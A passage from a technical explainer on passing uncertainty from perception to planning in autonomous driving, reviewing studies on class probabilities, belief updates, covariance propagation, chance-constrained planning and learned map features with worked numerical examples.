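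Bunescu then tested a program that finds mentions of people in documents. When it used features from the parser, which makes far more mistakes than the tagger, weighting those features by their probabilities raised the area under its precision-recall curve from 74.38 to 76.78 out of 100. This test used only the probabilities attached to the best parse, because including all the alternatives would have taken too long to compute. So even a single answer with a confidence attached can help, and the benefit seems to grow as the earlier stage becomes less reliable.

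### Passing uncertainty through a driving system

McAllister and colleagues argue that every component of a driving system should accept the uncertainty of the component before it and pass on the uncertainty of its own output. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of an automated one. The perception component detects the car but fails to detect that it is in the turning lane and has its indicator on. If the perception component passes on hard labels, the prediction component receives no evidence that the car will turn.

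When the perception component passes probabilities, the prediction component can take less likely lanes into account. Suppose the perception component gives a probability of 0.3 that the car is in the turning lane, and 90% of cars in that lane turn. The probability of a turn is then at least 0.27, which is enough for the planner to slow down, even though the perception component is still wrong about the most likely lane.

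The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the perception component gives the turning lane a reasonable probability. If the component gave it 0.001, the planner would drive on. McAllister and colleagues also observed that roboticists had long built components that output probabilities but had done much less work on components that take them as input. A planner that accepts only a list of objects has to discard the probabilities.

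### Perception-Based Beliefs

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) shows how to feed a classifier's probabilities into a planner that accepts them. Its framework, PBP, is for agents that act on a belief, as in a POMDP.

At each step, such an agent predicts how its last action changed the state. It then multiplies the predicted probability of each state by a *likelihood*, the probability of the new observation in that state. The likelihood is easy to measure for a sensor that can only beep or stay silent, but for a camera it would require assigning a probability to every possible image of a red traffic light.

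An image classifier supplies the reverse, the probability of each state $s$ given the image $z$. PBP converts one into the other with Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(z \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(s \mid z)\,\Pr(z)}{\Pr(s)}$$

The term $\Pr(z)$ is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent rescales its belief to sum to one. The term $\Pr(s)$ is the *prior*, the probability of each state before anyone sees the image. A classifier's output reflects the prior in its training data, and the agent has to divide that prior out because the belief already contains its own prior.

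Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the training images, and the classifier outputs 0.1 for an image so dark that it shows nothing. If the agent's prior belief that a pedestrian is present is 0.5, the image should not change it. The next table shows what happens over three such images.

| | Before | After one image | After three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior divided out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior left in | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

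If the agent leaves the prior in, it becomes nearly certain after three blank images that the road is empty, because it mistakenly counts the rarity of pedestrians again with every image.

With the classifier's output written as $f(s' \mid z)$, the full update is

$$b'(s') \propto \frac{f(s' \mid z)}{\Pr(s')} \sum_s b(s)\,T(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ is the new one, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Schäfers and colleagues assume a uniform prior, in which case the division has no effect, and they prove that an exact classifier then gives the same belief as the standard update. The assumption suits a classifier whose training images are evenly split between states. For one trained on ordinary road images, in which pedestrians are rare, engineers would have to keep the division.

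The agent can combine likelihoods from different sensors by multiplying them. At a junction, for instance, a camera might observe the traffic light while a microphone detects an ambulance. This approach assumes that the image depends only on the visual part of the state, here the colour of the light. If the image also contains clues about something else, such as the car's position, the agent will ignore them but can still act sensibly.

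PBP also accounts for the classifier's mistakes during planning. The designers train the classifier on one set of labelled images and give the planner a different set. The planner runs each image in its set through the classifier and plans for the resulting beliefs. If it used the true labels, no image would be ambiguous, and it would plan as if every future image would reveal the state.

### What the agent does with a doubtful image

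Schäfers and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage from unreliable probabilities. Both use a separate score $u$ between 0 and 1 for how uncertain the classifier is about an image. By default, they estimate $u$ with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

The threshold version ignores an image if $u$ exceeds a limit, usually 0.1. It does this by replacing the classifier's output with equal probabilities for all states, which leaves the belief unchanged. If $u$ is below 0.5, the weighted version gives the equal probabilities a weight of $u$ and the classifier's output a weight of $1-u$. Above 0.5, it ignores the image. With two possible states and $u = 0.4$, a classifier output of 0.9 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$.

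If the classifier gives zero probability to every state the agent still considers possible, the updated probabilities are all zero and cannot be rescaled to sum to one, so the agent starts again from a uniform belief.

### Results in three environments

The tests used three small simulated environments:

- In *Intersection*, a car must cross a junction when the light is not red and no ambulance is coming. It sees real photographs of traffic lights and hears an unreliable siren signal. Crossing on red costs 100, crossing with an ambulance coming costs another 200, and each step of waiting costs 1.
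- In *FlowerGrid*, an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, each with its own species of flower, and has to work out where it is from photographs of the flowers. It must pick one target flower, avoid the poisonous ones and reach the exit. Its moves go astray up to 40% of the time.
- In *FrozenLake*, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, using pictures of its position. The ice is sometimes slippery. There is a small version with 16 cells and a large one with 64.

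The table gives the average total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Higher is better.

| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake, small | FrozenLake, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Classifier's output used as the belief, no memory | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end learning from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Oracle that receives the true visual state | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
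| Planner that ignores the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

On FlowerGrid, PBP achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect vision would bring over ignoring the images. Without memory, the same classifier and planner achieved 62%. The classifier was less accurate on flowers than on the other images, and PBP could make up for a bad photograph with earlier photographs and its model of how the agent moves. In the other environments, one image was usually enough and memory added nothing. At the intersection, the version without memory scored slightly higher.

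The comparison with end-to-end learning is weaker evidence about the effect of output form, because PBP started with the exact rules for how actions change the state. The end-to-end method, a deep Q-network, had to learn everything from 300,000 steps of experience. PBP might lose much of its lead where nobody can write those rules down.

The choice of planner also made a large difference. All the PBP scores in the table come from a planner called HSVI. With another standard planner, POMCP, the threshold version scored 30.8 on FlowerGrid and −15.7 at the intersection, where ignoring the images scored about the same. Schäfers and colleagues attribute the poor scores to a slow implementation, which would have kept POMCP from finding good actions in the time available even though its beliefs stayed close to the correct ones.

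### Noisy images and overconfidence

In further tests, Schäfers and colleagues replaced a growing share of the images with corrupted versions. Some had enough black and white specks to cut the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and others were nothing but specks. PBP's performance fell more slowly than the other methods' did, and in most cases PBP did better than ignoring the images unless almost all of them were corrupted.

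The intersection was the exception, because the classifier there often gave the wrong colour with high confidence when the photograph was noisy, and the uncertainty scores did not detect the problem. A belief update is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose the car's belief that the light is red is 0.95, and the only alternative is green. If a noisy image produces a probability of 0.999 for green, the belief in green rises from 0.05 to 0.98. If the classifier had output 0.9, the belief in green would have risen only to 0.32. The same multiplication that let one strong look outweigh two weak ones in the three-look example lets one wrong image outweigh all the earlier evidence here.

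According to the appendices of *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), the designers had calibrated the classifier with *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The best constant for the traffic lights was 0.961, which makes the probabilities slightly more extreme. The noisy photographs needed the opposite adjustment.

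Ignoring doubtful images had mixed results. At the intersection, a stricter limit on uncertainty improved the score when many images were noisy. On FlowerGrid it lowered the score, and PBP did best with no limit. The number of classes probably explains much of this. An accuracy of 40% is barely better than a random guess among three colours (33%) but ten times better than one among 25 flowers (4%), where it still supplies a great deal of evidence. The weighted version did well in both environments without tuning, so it is the more sensible default.

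None of these experiments compares probabilities with hard labels. Every method received class probabilities, raw images, the true visual state or no images. A direct comparison would give the same planner only the classifier's label and use the confusion matrix as the likelihood, so that the agent could still build up a belief over time. PBP's 11.5-point lead over the version without memory on FlowerGrid therefore measures the value of memory, and a belief built from labels might have produced much of the same gain.

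### Soft and hard labels from the same output

Wang and Li (2026) made a direct comparison in a different field. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, they asked three language models to classify texts and give a probability for each category. They kept the probabilities as a "soft" label and took the most probable category as the "hard" label. Both labels came from the same answer, so they differed only in the information that the hard label discards.

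The downstream tasks were regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with other factors. One estimated how often left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets publish opinion, compared with centrist ones. The others were about hate speech on different platforms and types of protest by year and region. Wang and Li measured how far each estimate was from the one they would have obtained with human labels for every text.

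When they used the models' output directly, soft labels gave the smaller error in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They then corrected the output using a few hundred human judgments. For text $i$, the simpler of their two corrections replaces the model's value $g_i$ with

$$g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if people labelled that text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting it for labelling. On average over the random selection, this equals the human label whatever the model's value was. A more informative value still helps, because it leaves smaller gaps for the human labels to fill and so makes the estimate less noisy.

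After correction, soft labels had lower error in all nine comparisons. The reduction was 3.4% to 20.8% with this method, and 0.6% to 4.1% with a second method that learns the correction from the human labels. The largest gain came in a case where soft labels had been much worse before correction. For the model Qwen3-32B on news opinion, the errors in percentage points were as follows.

| | Soft label | Hard label |
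|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.80 | 12.27 |
| Simple correction | 9.82 | 12.40 |

The probabilities contained more information, but the harm from taking them at face value outweighed the benefit of the extra information. Blackwell's theorem does not apply to a user who simply trusts the numbers, because it assumes that the user knows how a signal relates to the truth.

Wang and Li also tested whether the gain came merely from using decimals instead of ones and zeros. They simulated soft labels that only recoded the hard ones, giving every text with the same hard label the same probabilities. With the learned correction, these soft labels and the hard labels gave identical results. In the real data, the extra information in the soft labels partly reflected ambiguity. Among sentences that a model had labelled "factual", those with a higher probability generally had more human annotators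 who agreed. The same was true of sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but not of those labelled "mixed".

With the learned correction, soft labels modestly reduced the number of human judgments needed to match the accuracy of hard labels, by about 6–12% on news opinion and 7–11% on protests. The reductions on hate speech were smaller and less consistent. Correction is also easier in a regression than in driving, because researchers can have people label a sample of the texts they are studying. A car has no human labels for the road ahead, so engineers have to make any correction beforehand, using images from other drives.

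## How uncertainty is carried from perception to planning

Perception estimates where a pedestrian is now, and a forecaster uses that estimate to give the planner a prediction of where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. If the forecaster takes only the most likely class and position as input, the uncertainty that perception measured never reaches the planner. McAllister and colleagues recommended *uncertainty propagation*, in which every component passes its uncertainty on.

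### How a position error grows

Suppose a tracker estimates a pedestrian's position with a standard error of 0.3 metres and their speed with a standard error of 0.5 metres per second, and the two errors are independent. If the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed, the position error after $t$ seconds is the original position error plus $t$ times the speed error, so its variance is $0.3^2 + (0.5t)^2$.

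This is a case of *first-order covariance propagation*. If a forecaster computes $y = f(x)$ from an input with covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, the covariance of its output is approximately

$$\Sigma_y \approx J\,\Sigma_x J^\top$$

where $J$, the *Jacobian*, is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the pedestrian, $x$ consists of position and speed, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & t\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

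| Seconds ahead | Standard error of position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m |
| 8 | 4.0 m |

Forecasters usually add a further term for the chance that the pedestrian turns or changes speed, which would make these figures larger.

Nearly all the growth comes from the speed error, because the same error applies throughout the forecast. If a forecaster instead drew an independent speed error every tenth of a second, the errors would largely cancel, and the figure at 3 seconds would be 0.4 metres. *The Past Does Matter* (2022) shows that common methods for learned models of motion similarly treat errors in the model as independent of errors in the state, which changes the predicted spread.

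The formula is exact for steady walking, because the new position is a linear function of the old position and speed. It is an approximation for turning movements. Suppose a cyclist will travel 15 metres in a straight line, and the estimate of their heading has a standard error of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees).

| | First-order formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance forward | 15.0 m | 13.2 m |
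| Standard error forward | 0 m | 2.3 m |
| Standard error sideways | 7.5 m | 6.7 m |

A tiny change of heading moves the cyclist sideways but hardly forwards or backwards, so the Jacobian contains a zero and the formula gives no forward uncertainty. With a heading error of 0.1 radians, the formula would put the mean within 10 centimetres of the right place. Spacecraft engineers face the same limit. *Efficient Nonlinear Uncertainty Quantification for Spaceflight Leveraging Nonlinear Expansions* (2026) describes the first-order method as extremely fast and often adequate when the uncertainty is small and the motion is close to linear. *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025) presents checks that take little computation and detect when the method is failing.

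*Monte Carlo* sampling avoids the linear approximation. The forecaster draws many possible present states, moves each one forward and uses the spread of the results. Samples can also represent a pedestrian who will either cross or wait, whereas a single Gaussian would be centred between the two. However, sampling can miss rare events. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 100 samples will contain no collision about 90% of the time. Even so, the first-order formula cannot replace sampling when the motion is strongly nonlinear. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (2026) simulated a robot guided by X-ray images and concluded that the formula shows which errors matter most, but that estimating the worst-case risk requires sampling.

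For a state of $N$ numbers, the *unscented transform* moves $2N+1$ carefully chosen points forward, so a position and velocity in two dimensions require nine points. It usually captures the main effects of curvature on the mean and covariance, but gives little information about the tails. None of these methods can correct a wrong input covariance.

### Forecasters that accept uncertainty

Most forecasters are now neural networks, so engineers also have to train them to use the uncertainty they receive. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for class probabilities. It adapts Trajectron++, an established forecaster that outputs a *Gaussian mixture*, meaning several possible paths, each with a probability and a covariance at every time step. Trajectron++ uses a hard label to choose which parts of its network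 to run. The new version, HAICU, uses the same network for every road user and appends the class probabilities to each past position, velocity and acceleration.

They also examined a large driving dataset from Lyft and found that the most likely class changed for 2.1% of road users while they were being observed. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these changes, so simple smoothing would not have removed most label changes like those in Tempe. Lyft's class probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so the team released a new dataset, PUP, of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the perception system's unfiltered probabilities.

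The tests on PUP included a version of HAICU that received only hard labels. The table gives forecasting errors over 3 seconds. Negative log-likelihood can fall below zero here because positions are continuous, and lower is still better.

| Forecaster | Average error | Error at 3 seconds | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.75 m | 1.52 m | 0.04 |
| HAICU with hard labels | 0.69 m | 1.41 m | −0.23 |
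| HAICU with class probabilities | 0.65 m | 1.35 m | −0.35 |

Class probabilities helped HAICU, but the version using hard labels already achieved 60–70% of the improvement over Trajectron++. That portion came from other changes, such as sharing one network across classes and using a simpler model of motion. On the Lyft data, where the probabilities contained little more information than the labels, the two versions performed almost identically.

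The PUP probabilities are probably far from calibrated. Their average entropy for cars is 1.10, about the same as for an even split among three classes. On a separate test set from the same region, the same perception system ranked the correct class first 96.8% of the time. Calibrated probabilities with that accuracy would have an average entropy of at most about 0.2. Unless the PUP scenes are much harder, the system assigns too little probability to the class it ranks first. HAICU can still benefit from these probabilities because it learns from examples how a given set of probabilities relates to movement.

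*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin et al., 2021) reports that giving a forecaster the tracker's covariance, which describes uncertainty about position, did not change the uncertainty of its forecasts. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which gives the highest score to a very narrow distribution placed exactly on the recorded path. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same objective heavily penalizes a narrow distribution that misses the path. To address the problem, the paper adds a second term that penalizes the distance between the forecast and a Gaussian centred on the true position, with the tracker's covariance.

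With a real detector and tracker on nuScenes, the extra term reduced the forecast error at 3 seconds from 3.66 to 3.09 metres. If the forecasts were calibrated, about 86% of true positions would fall within two standard deviations. The share was 15% for Trajectron++ and 55% for the new method, so the new method was still substantially overconfident. The new method also trains the forecaster to imitate the tracker's covariance, including any error in it.

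A tracker may also be unable to determine which detection belongs to which person. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic et al., 2026) combines this uncertainty with ordinary position error using the law of total variance, which adds the average variance within each candidate to the variance between candidates. Suppose two equally plausible detections are 2 metres apart, each with a standard error of 0.3 metres. The combined variance is $0.09 + 1$, which gives a standard error of 1.04 metres around a midpoint where neither detection lies. The forecaster receives a reasonable measure of how uncertain the position is, but no information that there are two candidates. Forecasters can also take uncertainty about the map as input.

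### From a forecast to a safety margin

Many planners that use these forecasts rely on *model predictive control* (MPC). The planner computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first, then measures the state again and repeats the computation (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

Uncertainty enters through a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of breaking a safety rule to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$. If the error is Gaussian and the boundary is a straight line, this becomes an ordinary safety margin. In the form given by *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020), the car must keep the predicted position at least

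$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma$$

from the boundary, where $\sigma$ is the standard error in that direction and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a risk of 1% the multiplier is 2.33. The pedestrian in the earlier table would need a margin of 3.6 metres at 3 seconds and 9.3 metres at 8 seconds, which is more than two traffic lanes.

For another vehicle, the planner can draw an ellipse around the predicted position $\mu$ that contains the vehicle's centre with probability $p$. It consists of all points $y$ for which

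$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta, \qquad \beta = -2\ln(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.95$, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations in each direction. The planner then enlarges it to allow for the vehicles' shapes. Two parallel cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, touch when their centres are within 4.5 metres lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways, so the planner adds a rectangle reaching that far in each direction around every point of the ellipse. If the sideways standard deviation is 0.5 metres, a car passing alongside must keep its centre at least $1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0$ metres sideways from the other car's predicted centre.

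Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) use this construction in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* and call it the minimal region that guarantees a collision probability of at most $1-p$. It is the smallest region that avoids every position in the ellipse, but a smaller region would give the same guarantee. In the example, a collision occurs only if the other car is at least 1.2 metres from its estimated position in one particular direction. The probability of this is about 0.7%, well below the 5% limit. A distance of 2.6 metres would bring the risk to 5%. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2021), in *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty*, similarly criticise earlier approximations because their loose upper bounds can make a planner overly conservative.

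The guarantee can also be weaker than it looks, because it applies to only one time step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a constraint at each stage does not automatically provide a guarantee over all stages. A car that accepted a 5% risk at each of ten steps would face a total risk of about 40% if the risks were independent, but close to 5% if one persistent error caused them all.

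### Two forecasters with the same planner

Shah and colleagues gave the same MPC planner forecasts from HAICU, Trajectron++ and a simple rule that assumes every vehicle keeps its present velocity. The simple rule used a fixed standard error of 0.14 metres. They trained both neural forecasters on PUP and tested them in closed loop on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, with simulated vehicles that react to the car. The planning horizon was either 3 or 8 seconds, divided into ten steps. Progress is measured relative to an expert driver's, and time to collision assumes that the car keeps its current speed.

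| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3 seconds | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Progress, 3 seconds | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Time to collision, 3 seconds | 1.44 s | 0.89 s | 0.71 s |
| Overall score, 8 seconds | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress, 8 seconds | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 seconds | 2.52 s | 1.19 s | 1.69 s |

The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. If the results are independent, HAICU's lead at 8 seconds is more than three standard errors over Trajectron++ but only slightly more than one over constant velocity. The lead over constant velocity and the differences at 3 seconds are too small to show which method is better.

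In a second experiment, they multiplied every forecast covariance by a constant before passing it to the planner.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU score | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

HAICU scored best with its covariances cut to a third, and Shah and colleagues conclude that its forecasts are too cautious. But the gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is smaller than its standard error, and smaller than the gap between the unscaled 0.73 in this test and HAICU's 0.79 in the main results. Even if the gain is real, it might come from the planner's keep-out region, which is wider than necessary. In the example of two parallel cars, multiplying the covariance by 0.45 would remove exactly the excess width, even if the forecast was perfectly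 calibrated.

Trajectron++'s overall score falls fairly steadily as the covariances grow, and more smoothly than HAICU's, although progress and time to collision fluctuate. Shah and colleagues, however, describe its response to scaling as erratic, with no clear trend in any measure, and attribute this to poor calibration. Very wide margins gave worse driving for both forecasters.

### What explains HAICU's lead

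The paper attributes HAICU's lead to uncertainty propagation and better calibration. But nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so the closed-loop gain cannot have come from passing them at run time. Training with them may have produced a better forecaster, but HAICU also differs from Trajectron++ in other ways, which had already helped it when it was given hard labels, although the paper calls the class input the only difference between the two.

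A direct test would give the same forecaster either labels or probabilities and use its forecasts to drive in closed loop. An earlier study, *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* by Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, came close. It compared the two forecasters on PUP, where class probabilities are available. HAICU's forecasts were clearly better, but the resulting plans were nearly identical, with average errors of 0.449 and 0.454 metres. The test was open-loop, so small differences could not build up. The later study ran in closed loop but did not have class probabilities.

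Calibration doesn't explain the lead either, at least as expected calibration error measures it. On nuPlan, HAICU's error was slightly higher than Trajectron++'s at 3 seconds (0.19 against 0.17) and the same at 8 seconds (0.13). HAICU did have a lower negative log-likelihood, which Shah and colleagues treat as evidence of better calibration. But narrower forecasts can also lower this measure, and it did not predict how well the planner drove with each of the three methods. At 8 seconds, constant velocity had a negative log-likelihood of about 1,720, compared with 1.95 for HAICU and 3.29 for Trajectron++, yet the planner drove much better with it than with Trajectron++. Constant velocity's tiny covariance makes it extremely overconfident about distant positions, but the planner recalculates constantly and may rarely need those positions to be accurate.

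The width of the forecasts is a more plausible explanation. The entropies reported for 8 seconds imply that a typical Trajectron++ ellipse covered about 6.5 times the area of a HAICU ellipse. The implied standard errors are roughly 2.4 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.95 metres for HAICU. At 95% coverage, the planner would keep a sideways distance of 7.7 metres from another car with Trajectron++ and 4.1 metres with HAICU, which fits Trajectron++'s poor progress.

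If the scaling experiment used the 8-second horizon, forecast width may account for roughly half the gap between HAICU's score and Trajectron++'s. Multiplying HAICU's covariances by five makes its forecasts almost as wide as Trajectron++'s and lowers its score from 0.73 to 0.64, about halfway to Trajectron++'s 0.56. The rest of the gap could come from where the forecasts place other vehicles, since in one example Trajectron++ missed a possible right turn.

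### Removing one source of uncertainty at a time

The pipeline in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) passes three kinds of uncertainty to the planner: what another driver intends to do, how closely they will follow the expected path, and where both vehicles are now. Its tracker runs one filter for each manoeuvre, such as going straight or turning left, and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the observations. The unscented method then projects each manoeuvre forward in time. The system adds the covariances of the two vehicles' positions and computes a collision probability for each manoeuvre. If the collision probability for the most likely manoeuvre exceeds 1%, the planner may use only the part of its lane that the other car will not cross.

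They simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a junction, then repeated them with one component altered.

| System | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0% |
| Intent replaced by a random guess | 29% |
| Forecast replaced by a straight line | 9% |
| Near-perfect position measurements, so a smaller covariance | 5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of uncertainty are necessary. However, the first two changes also made the estimates themselves worse, because the random intent was wrong two thirds of the time and a straight line can't predict a turn. A test of intent uncertainty alone would keep the most likely manoeuvre and discard only its probability. The third change comes closest to isolating the effect of a covariance, but five collisions versus none in 100 trials is weak evidence.

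The full pipeline also discards much of the intent uncertainty at the last step, because the planner considers only the most likely manoeuvre. Suppose another driver has a 0.55 chance of going straight, which is harmless, and a 0.45 chance of turning into the car's path, which would almost certainly cause a collision. The planner would treat the whole lane as safe. Weighting the risk of each manoeuvre by its probability would give a total of about 45%, far above the 1% limit, although Xu and colleagues argue that such weighting can underestimate danger. They expect the position covariance to grow when intent is unclear, but it may not grow before a junction, where drivers with different intentions may still be in the same place and moving at the same speed.

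Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared estimated with fixed uncertainty in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*. Their detector finds vehicles in laser scans and estimates a covariance for each bounding box. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, as PBP did, and has an extra output for sensor noise. The planner grows a tree of possible paths and rejects any point where the estimated collision probability exceeds 5%. They compared this planner with one that gave every object the same uncertainty and another that treated the boxes as exact. The tests covered lane changes in dense traffic and a left turn, with 100 trials at each of six planning moments.

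| Uncertainty given to the planner | Collision-free paths |
|---|---|
| Estimated for each object | 93–99% |
| Same for every object | 97–100% |
| None | 79–94% |

Accounting for uncertainty was clearly safer than ignoring it, but the fixed amount was at least as safe as the estimates in five of the six cases. The estimates did help the car reach its goal. At the first lane-change moment, the planner with fixed uncertainty found a collision-free path to the goal in only 24% of trials, compared with 53% for the planner with estimates, and its paths were 20% longer. Li and colleagues tested only one fixed amount, and a smaller one might have narrowed the difference.

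### When margins add up

Fixed margins become a bigger problem when several components add their own. Suppose tracking, forecasting and steering have independent standard errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The standard error of their sum is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71 \text{ metres}$$

and a planner that receives all three covariances can limit the risk to 1% with a margin of 1.6 metres. If each component instead pads its own output by 2.33 standard errors, the margins add up to 2.8 metres. The risk falls to about 4 in 100,000, but a car with 2 metres to spare will now stop behind an obstacle that it could have passed. This is one of the stronger practical arguments for passing covariances rather than enlarged boxes. It requires every component to report its uncertainty honestly and leave the margin to the planner, and the simple sum of variances assumes that the errors are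 independent.

Roboticists call the extreme case the *freezing robot problem*. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which the planner decides that every way forward is unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. It argues that milder forms, such as a car creeping across an intersection, appear well before a complete stop.

Xu and colleagues also tested a planner that used the same forecasts as their own but applied a chance constraint at every time step. The required clearance grew with the covariances along the horizon, and in 14% of planning cycles it exceeded the width of the lane, leaving no acceptable plan. The car then repeated its last workable command. It collided in 10% of trials, mostly because of this fallback, and reached its goal in only 58%.

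Better models can reduce the growth in predicted uncertainty. Xu and colleagues use a forecaster that models drivers as steering back towards the middle of their lane, which keeps the predicted covariance from increasing without limit. A planner can also account for the observations it will receive before it has to act, or work out which uncertainty is worth resolving, as in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026). But in a crowd, even perfect forecasts of each person may not be enough. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work showing that a robot can still freeze if its planner has no model of cooperation, because the forecasts don't account for people making room for a robot that moves forward.

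## The case for passing learned features

Class probabilities and covariances describe only the quantities that engineers decided to estimate. A half-open car door or the direction of a pedestrian's gaze can change what a car should do. The camera image may show both, but a planner that receives only a pedestrian probability of 0.2 and a position can't take either into account. Learned features may still contain this information.

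### What a readable output leaves out

Suppose the last layer of a classifier turns 256 features $h$ into scores $z = Wh$ for three categories, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on two differences between scores. The features can therefore vary in at least 254 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

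The features contain at least as much information about the road as any probability computed from them, by the data-processing inequality. Correct probabilities are still enough for the planner if they cover everything the loss depends on. The case for features is therefore strongest when nobody can list all those things. Engineers could add outputs for gaze and car doors, but each would need its own labelled examples.

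The extra directions may contain nothing useful, though. Training a network only to tell pedestrians from signposts does nothing to preserve the direction of gaze. The second part of the argument is therefore to train perception and planning together. Let perception compute features $h$ with parameters $\theta$, and let the planner turn $h$ into an action $a$ with loss $L$. The chain rule gives the effect of the perception parameters on the loss:

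$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is zero for any feature that doesn't affect the action, so training improves perception only where it affects the driving. A hard label blocks this signal because a small change in the features usually doesn't change the label, but probabilities let the signal through. Joint training can require a lot of data, which may be one reason the end-to-end learner in the PBP tests did worse than a planner that started with the rules of motion.

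### Three forms of the same map

*Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It gave forecasting models the road layout in three forms and measured how well they predicted vehicle movement in the nuScenes data.

The layout came from four map estimators. Each one converts camera images into a *bird's-eye-view grid*, which divides the ground around the car into cells and stores a list of features for each cell. In one of them, MapTR, the grid has 200 by 100 cells, each 0.3 metres across. A decoder then turns the grid into lines for road edges, lane dividers and crosswalks. The forecasters received one of the following:

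- the decoded lines, as a series of points
- the same lines with a spread for each point in each direction and a probability for each type of line, a method from Gu, Song and colleagues' *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024)
- the features in the grid

Gu and colleagues used two forecasters. HiVT, a transformer, could do without the decoded map lines entirely and instead compare the patch of grid under each vehicle with every other patch. DenseTNT chooses likely endpoints along the lanes, so it always kept the decoded map, and "features" in its case means the map plus features. With three of the map estimators, they attached the local features to each point of the map. With the fourth, StreamMapNet, they used features in place of the vehicles' past paths.

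They trained the map estimators first and the forecasters afterwards, so the experiment compares forms of output and does not test joint training. Each forecaster used 2 seconds of observations to predict six possible paths for the next 3 seconds. The table gives the average error of the best path, in metres.

| Forecaster and map estimator | Map | Map with uncertainty | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
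| HiVT, MapTR | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.362 |
| HiVT, MapTRv2 | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.384 |
| HiVT, MapTRv2-Centerline | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.365 |
| HiVT, StreamMapNet | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.380 |
| DenseTNT, MapTR | 1.046 | 1.119 | 0.761 |
| DenseTNT, MapTRv2 | 1.265 | 1.323 | 1.123 |
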